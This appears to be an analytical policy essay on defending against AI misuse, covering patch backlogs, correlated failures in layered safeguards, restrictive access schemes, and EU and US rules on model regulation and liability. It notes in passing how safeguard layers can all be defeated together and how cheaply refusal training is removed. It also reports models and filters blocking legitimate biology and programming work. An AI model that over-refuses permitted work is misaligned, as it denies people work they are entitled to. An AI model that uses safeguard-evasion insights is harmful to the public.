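In software, the defence outside the model is to fix flaws before attackers use them. Someone has to find a flaw and report it to the program's maintainers, who confirm it and then write, test and publish a correction (a patch). Everyone who uses the program then has to install the patch. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the other steps.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations that secure the world's most critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the aim as giving defenders time to fix flaws before attackers got similar models. Rescorla cites Mozilla's report that Anthropic's model found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

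Fixing flaws is harder to speed up than finding them. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI models were speeding up the discovery of flaws beyond what the existing system for handling reports could keep up with.

A team that can fix 20 flaws a month but receives 200 reports a month will have a backlog of 1,080 unfixed flaws after six months. Anthropic therefore wants governments to fund enough capacity to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports as in mid-2026, each within a week.

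A backlog matters less if attackers ignore most of the flaws in it. If they exploited only 1.5% of all flaws, the overloaded team would need to fix only three of each month's 200. It could easily do that if it knew which three to fix.

Even if attackers exploited only a small share of known flaws, that would be less reassuring than it looks. If the share stayed the same while AI doubled the number of known flaws, attackers would exploit twice as many. The share could also rise. Attackers used to need a lot of time to turn a flaw into a working attack, but models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do much of that work. Once attackers have similar tools, they will have more flaws to choose from in the backlog of unfixed ones.

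Rescorla reports an argument by Holley, writing for Mozilla, that a program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders with good AI tools can eventually remove them all. Rescorla thinks this may prove true but expects attackers to outpace defenders for some time, because both will find the same flaws and attackers can exploit them before millions of users install the fixes. Mozilla also had early access to the model, unlike most maintainers.

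A more thorough remedy is to rewrite old programs in languages that make whole classes of flaws impossible. This used to cost far too much, but in 2026 developers used Anthropic's Fable to move Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the safer language Rust in less than two weeks. Rescorla cautions that people can't easily review so much new code, so nobody yet knows how much security such rewrites add.

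### How much layers add

None of these defences has to be perfect if an attacker must get past several. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

The failures are often not independent. Suppose a single weakness defeats every layer at once in a share *c* of attempts, and each layer separately misses a share *q* of the rest. With *n* layers, the share that gets through is

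*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

The second term shrinks quickly as the provider adds layers, but the first doesn't change. In both columns of the table, each layer alone misses 10% of attacks.

| Number of layers | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if a shared weakness defeats all layers in 5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

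If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and a shared weakness lets 5% of attacks through all of them, about 50 times as many attacks succeed as if the layers failed independently. A fourth layer with the same weakness adds almost no protection. Reducing the shared weakness from 5% to 1% would cut the total to about 1.1%, which no number of extra layers could do. A provider that tests each layer separately will measure a 10% failure rate for each and may wrongly conclude that the combination lets through 0.1%. It has to attack all the layers together to find the actual rate.

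Refusal training, a prompt classifier and an answer classifier may share weaknesses. The developer may have trained all three on the same examples. They also judge the same text, so a request that is harmless in itself, such as one for a work email, passes all three. A layer that uses different information adds more protection. A DNA supplier, for example, doesn't see the attacker's prompts but can screen the sequence he orders, which no prompt can change.

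OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra follow this principle up to a point. They combine the model's refusals, classifiers, and offline detection, in which OpenAI looks for abuse after the fact. Offline detection can use an account's history, but an attacker with an account stolen from a respected security firm might get past all three.

A survey that predates most of these schemes gives some idea of which layers experts trust. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take against four kinds of risk (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024). The table shows how many agreed that certain measures would effectively reduce the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

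| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91% |
| Independent audits before release | 87% |
| Risk assessments before release | 86% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 84% |
| Careful selection of training data | 71% |
| Checks on customers' identities | 70% |
| Unlearning | 50% |
| Training the model to be harmless | 46% |

The experts had much more confidence in filters around the model than in training the model to be harmless. They had the most confidence in measures that let outsiders find out what is going on. But they had about as much confidence in careful selection of training data, which shapes the model's weights, as in identity checks.

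These are expert opinions rather than measurements. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it. This assumption favours audits and reports, which depend heavily on good oversight. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry. The survey also predates the large improvements in refusal training and classifiers in 2025 and 2026.

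### Attackers who avoid the provider

Identity checks, bans and classifiers no longer apply when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Rescorla concludes that nobody can practically stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, and that policy should focus on the harm they do with it. For weapons, this means controlling ingredients, watching for attempts to buy them, and doing ordinary police and intelligence work.

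The best reply is that control over the strongest models gives defenders time. An attacker who has to use an open-weight model must supply his own hardware and accept slightly worse results than the best models give. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls this period a "defender's window", in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before strong attack tools become common.

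The window is short, though, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A few months is enough time to patch a browser but not to replace the computers in a country's waterworks. Anthropic warns that the most important outside defences, such as stockpiles and disease monitoring, take years to build.

### Legitimate users who lose access

Access schemes turn away people with good reasons to apply. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it launched in September. Anthropic limits independent researchers to the lowest level of its security scheme and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, spies or police. A talented, honest student in a country with an unfriendly government has little chance of getting access.

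OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it was appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Five months later it gave a small group, including the US government, full access to Astra's hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations involved. The company also sees sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial interest in who gets them.

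Biologists have had a similar experience. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Anthropic told scientists in August 2026 that its scheme for biologists had only just enrolled its first participants. Its Fable models were still blocking professional biology at the time.

Providers can answer that the alternative is often to give nobody access. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Access has also widened as the schemes have matured. Since September, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for OpenAI's specialised biology model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic expects the security safeguards on Fable 5.1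 to interrupt programmers about 60% less often than those on Fable 5.

This answer is convincing for people waiting in a queue, but it does little for those the rules exclude because of where they live or because no institution will vouch for them. If providers published their requirements in advance, as Wybitul suggests, these people could at least find out what they lack.

### Defenders who did not build the model

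Defences outside the model move work from the company that built it to people who had no say in its release. Hospitals have to install patches more often, and DNA suppliers have to check more customers. Much of the internet relies on open-source programs whose maintainers have very small budgets, and these maintainers now receive large numbers of reports of flaws from other people's AI. Rescorla notes that some of the reports are duplicates, because several researchers found the same flaw with similar tools.

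AI companies have begun to share the cost. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in AI credits (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*). By April, OpenAI's security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. Defenders would have needed some of this help anyway, because the flaws existed before the models that found them.

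How much more developers should pay is a legal question. Computing credits solve only part of the problem, because a volunteer who uses them to run a powerful model on her program still has to find time to check the results and write the patches.

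## Should law and liability attach to the model or to its use?

Legislators can regulate the company that trains a model or the people and businesses that use it. The European Union does both, while American laws and bills on catastrophic risk concentrate on developers. Neither approach fully settles who should pay when a model's safeguards fail.

### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, which it sorts mainly by intended use. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and, with some exceptions for open-source models, give information to the businesses that build on it. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These providers must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks,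 report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The rules for a system depend on its purpose. One model could power both a recipe app and a program that ranks job applicants, but only the second counts as high-risk. The ranking program's provider must manage its risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and an employer who uses it must follow the instructions and assign someone to oversee it. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

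"Use" in these rules mostly means the purpose a business has for a product, so a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a phishing email is not operating a high-risk system as the rules define it. Deliberate misuse by criminals therefore falls mainly under the rules for models and under ordinary criminal law.

A voluntary EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Providers who sign it promise safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and retraining, given how they plan to release the model. The Code's examples include filtered training data and refusal training, as well as classifiers, access for vetted users only, and withholding the weights at first. It also lists methods that give quantitative safety guarantees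 as an option. So even the EU's rules for models rely heavily on safeguards around the model, and they don't require anyone to guarantee that misuse is impossible.

The duties for model providers took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai, explains that the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

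Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent these first formal requests on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check what providers say about their own models. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the new enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

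Most of the EU's rules on use will come later. The EU has postponed those for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. But businesses have had to disclose deepfakes since August 2026, and on 2 December 2026 a ban took effect on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people who have not consented. A provider that can't verify consent will have to refuse all requests for intimate images, the compromise that Narayanan and Kapoor accepted.

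### Developer duties in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law doesn't set a required level of safety for models. Each developer decides what to commit to in its plan, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer doesn't follow it.

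The main federal proposal, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, is similar, but it would also make the very largest developers hire licensed outside auditors (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. An earlier federal draft also concentrated on developers and left most businesses that deploy AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

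| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation that triggers the heavier model rules | 10²⁵ operations, but the provider can contest it | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations, adjustable by regulators |
| Do duties depend on the company's size? | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| Must the developer reduce catastrophic risk? | Yes | It must follow its own published plan | It must follow its own published plan; the largest also need outside audits |
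| Rules for particular uses | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | No | No |
| Position in December 2026 | Model rules enforceable | In force | Bill |

Both American texts build a form of marginal risk into the definition of catastrophe. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) puts the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If the incident involves help with a weapon, that help must be "not otherwise publicly available". SB 53 excludes information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. A developer in California therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's provides the same information, which avoids the creeping baseline problem.

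### Counting operations

Compute thresholds are the clearest example of a rule about the model. Training consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and a common estimate of the total is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in training. A model that uses 200 billion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* needed about 2 × 10²², hundreds of times less than either.

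Training compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that compute tracks a model's capabilities and risks, and that regulators needn't measure it again after every small round of further training. A threshold is an easy first filter that lets regulators ignore thousands of small models and spend their time examining the few large ones. The AI Act uses it in this way, since a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk.

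The objection is that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger. Policymakers have partly conceded this. Clark (2024) explains in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set its general threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

New figures from Anthropic make the objection much stronger. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for GPT-6 Astra. Two models of similar ability from rival companies could therefore fall on opposite sides of the American threshold.

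Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's very strongest models may have used more. The threshold might still catch those, but outsiders can't easily check, because companies usually keep these numbers secret and about half of the notable models in the database that Our World in Data uses have no figure.

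Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

Lowering the compute threshold only delays the point at which developers can train a model with a given ability without reaching it. If better methods divide the computation needed for that ability by *g* each year, a threshold ten times lower keeps covering it for another ln 10/ln *g* years, or 2.1 years if *g* = 3. The lower threshold also covers more models that are no longer remarkable, so regulators have to keep moving it or rely on something else.

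### Capabilities, companies and uses

A threshold based on capability is more direct. Developers' own safety frameworks already set such thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, and a law could do the same. But good tests are expensive, and a developer that faces new duties if its model does well has a reason to test it badly. A capability threshold also still needs an initial filter to decide which models to test.

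No convenient measurement taken during training could replace the tests either. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan was discussing loss in relation to how fast AI should advance, rather than misuse, but a regulator who relied on it to find dangerous models would also miss such differences in capability.

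Another option is to regulate the company as a whole. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that two models may differ only by a little further training, so regulators may prefer to deal with developers or families of models. A company's size is also harder to hide, and a test based on it would cover a large developer however efficiently it trained each model. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

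Current proposals combine the two. Anthropic suggests covering a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act has tiers based on revenue and spending. These tests exempt small firms, but a developer that gives its weights away may earn very little, and a small team can retrain a model that a large company published. Rules based on company size are therefore weakest for the open-weight models whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

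Rules on use avoid all these thresholds. A law that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders applies whichever model the customer used, if any. But legislators have to identify the dangerous uses one by one, and someone has to be able to enforce each rule.

### Who should pay?

A real guarantee would make liability simple. Suppose a developer promised that its model would never print the genetic sequence of smallpox. If the model did so and this harmed someone, the developer would have to pay, much as a seller pays for breaking a warranty. But this liability would also give developers a good reason to make very few promises. Laws such as SB 53 partly address this by requiring large developers to publish a safety plan.

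Without a guarantee against misuse, several parties may share the blame. One company trains the model, a second may host it on its servers, a third builds a product with it, and a user then commits a crime. The user is the most obviously guilty and could have avoided the harm at no cost. But the police may never find him, and he may have no money. It is then hard to decide which of the companies should pay.

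The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can prevent them most cheaply, the least-cost avoider. Suppose smoke from a factory does $1,000 of damage a year to a neighbouring laundry. A filter would cost the factory $200 a year, and drying the clothes indoors would cost the laundry $600. If the factory is liable, it buys the filter. If the laundry bears the loss, it spends $600 on drying indoors unless it can arrange to pay $200 for the factory's filter. Neighbours may be able to reach such an agreement, but the future victims of an AI-assisted fraud can't negotiate with a developer they have never met.

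The provider of a closed model is often the least-cost avoider. Suppose misuse causes $100 million of harm a year, and the provider can prevent $60 million of it with classifiers and monitoring that cost $5 million. If 1,000 business customers each had to build the same protection for $50,000, they would spend $50 million in total. Each would also have less information than the provider, because it has records only of its own users.

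This holds only for misuse that the provider can recognise. Making it liable for phishing emails that read like ordinary office mail would mostly lead it to refuse honest users or raise its prices. The email service could probably prevent that harm at lower cost. The provider is also not well placed to prevent an attack that someone splits between its model and another one.

### Liability for open weights

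The company that develops a closed model also runs it, but others can run an open-weight model. A firm that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can run classifiers and close accounts, much as a closed provider can. When someone runs the weights at home, nobody else can intervene. The developer's opportunity to prevent harm comes before release, when it can filter the training data, test how easily others can undo its safeguards, or decide not to publish the weights.

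Making developers liable for all the harm that results from a release could discourage useful releases. Suppose releasing a set of weights would bring honest users $300 million of benefit a year and lead to $100 million of harm, while the developer would earn only $20 million. Society would gain a net $200 million a year, but a fully liable developer would lose $80 million and so keep the weights private. A developer with no liability would release them even if the harm were $1 billion. Courts could take a middle course by making the developer pay only if it neglected precautions that cost less than the harm they would have prevented.

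The AI Act hardly applies to someone who strips out a model's safeguards and shares the result, though such a person seems an obvious candidate for liability. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Undoing refusal training takes a tiny fraction of that, so the threshold misses one of the most dangerous modifications anyone can make.

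The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a typical fraud victim would get nothing under it. It is also unclear when a successful jailbreak would make a model defective.

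Liability works worst for the largest harms, because no company can pay for them. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a company with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million. The threat of lawsuits would therefore give it reason to spend only a two-hundredth of what the risk justifies on prevention. This is a strong argument for imposing duties before release as well as damages afterwards. Anthropic wants both, and proposes that complying with a federal law should not make a developer immune from liability under state law.

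### The case for each

The best argument for duties on developers is that a rule that takes effect only when somebody misuses a model may come too late, because nobody can recall a pathogen or a set of published weights. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulating the most capable models like aircraft. Outsiders would test each one for four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants lighter rules for applications of AI such as new medicines, where he worries more that regulators will delay benefits than that they will miss risks.

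The comparison with aircraft supports less than he suggests, because certifying a plane mainly guards against accidents rather than misuse. After the hijackings of September 2001, the United States required stronger cockpit doors, which are part of the plane, and also much stricter airport checks.

California governor Gavin Newsom argued the opposite when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Kaplan's figures support that warning. Rescorla's case for policy aimed at harmful uses is stronger still for open-weight models, since a law that binds American developers does not affect weights already downloaded from a company in China.

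A person planning mass murder will not be deterred by a rule against using AI for it. Rules on use can stop him only if they bind someone whose help he needs, such as a DNA supplier. If he needs no such help, as in many cyberattacks, the developer may be the only party the law can usefully reach. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, sets its threshold by model size and mostly requires disclosure.
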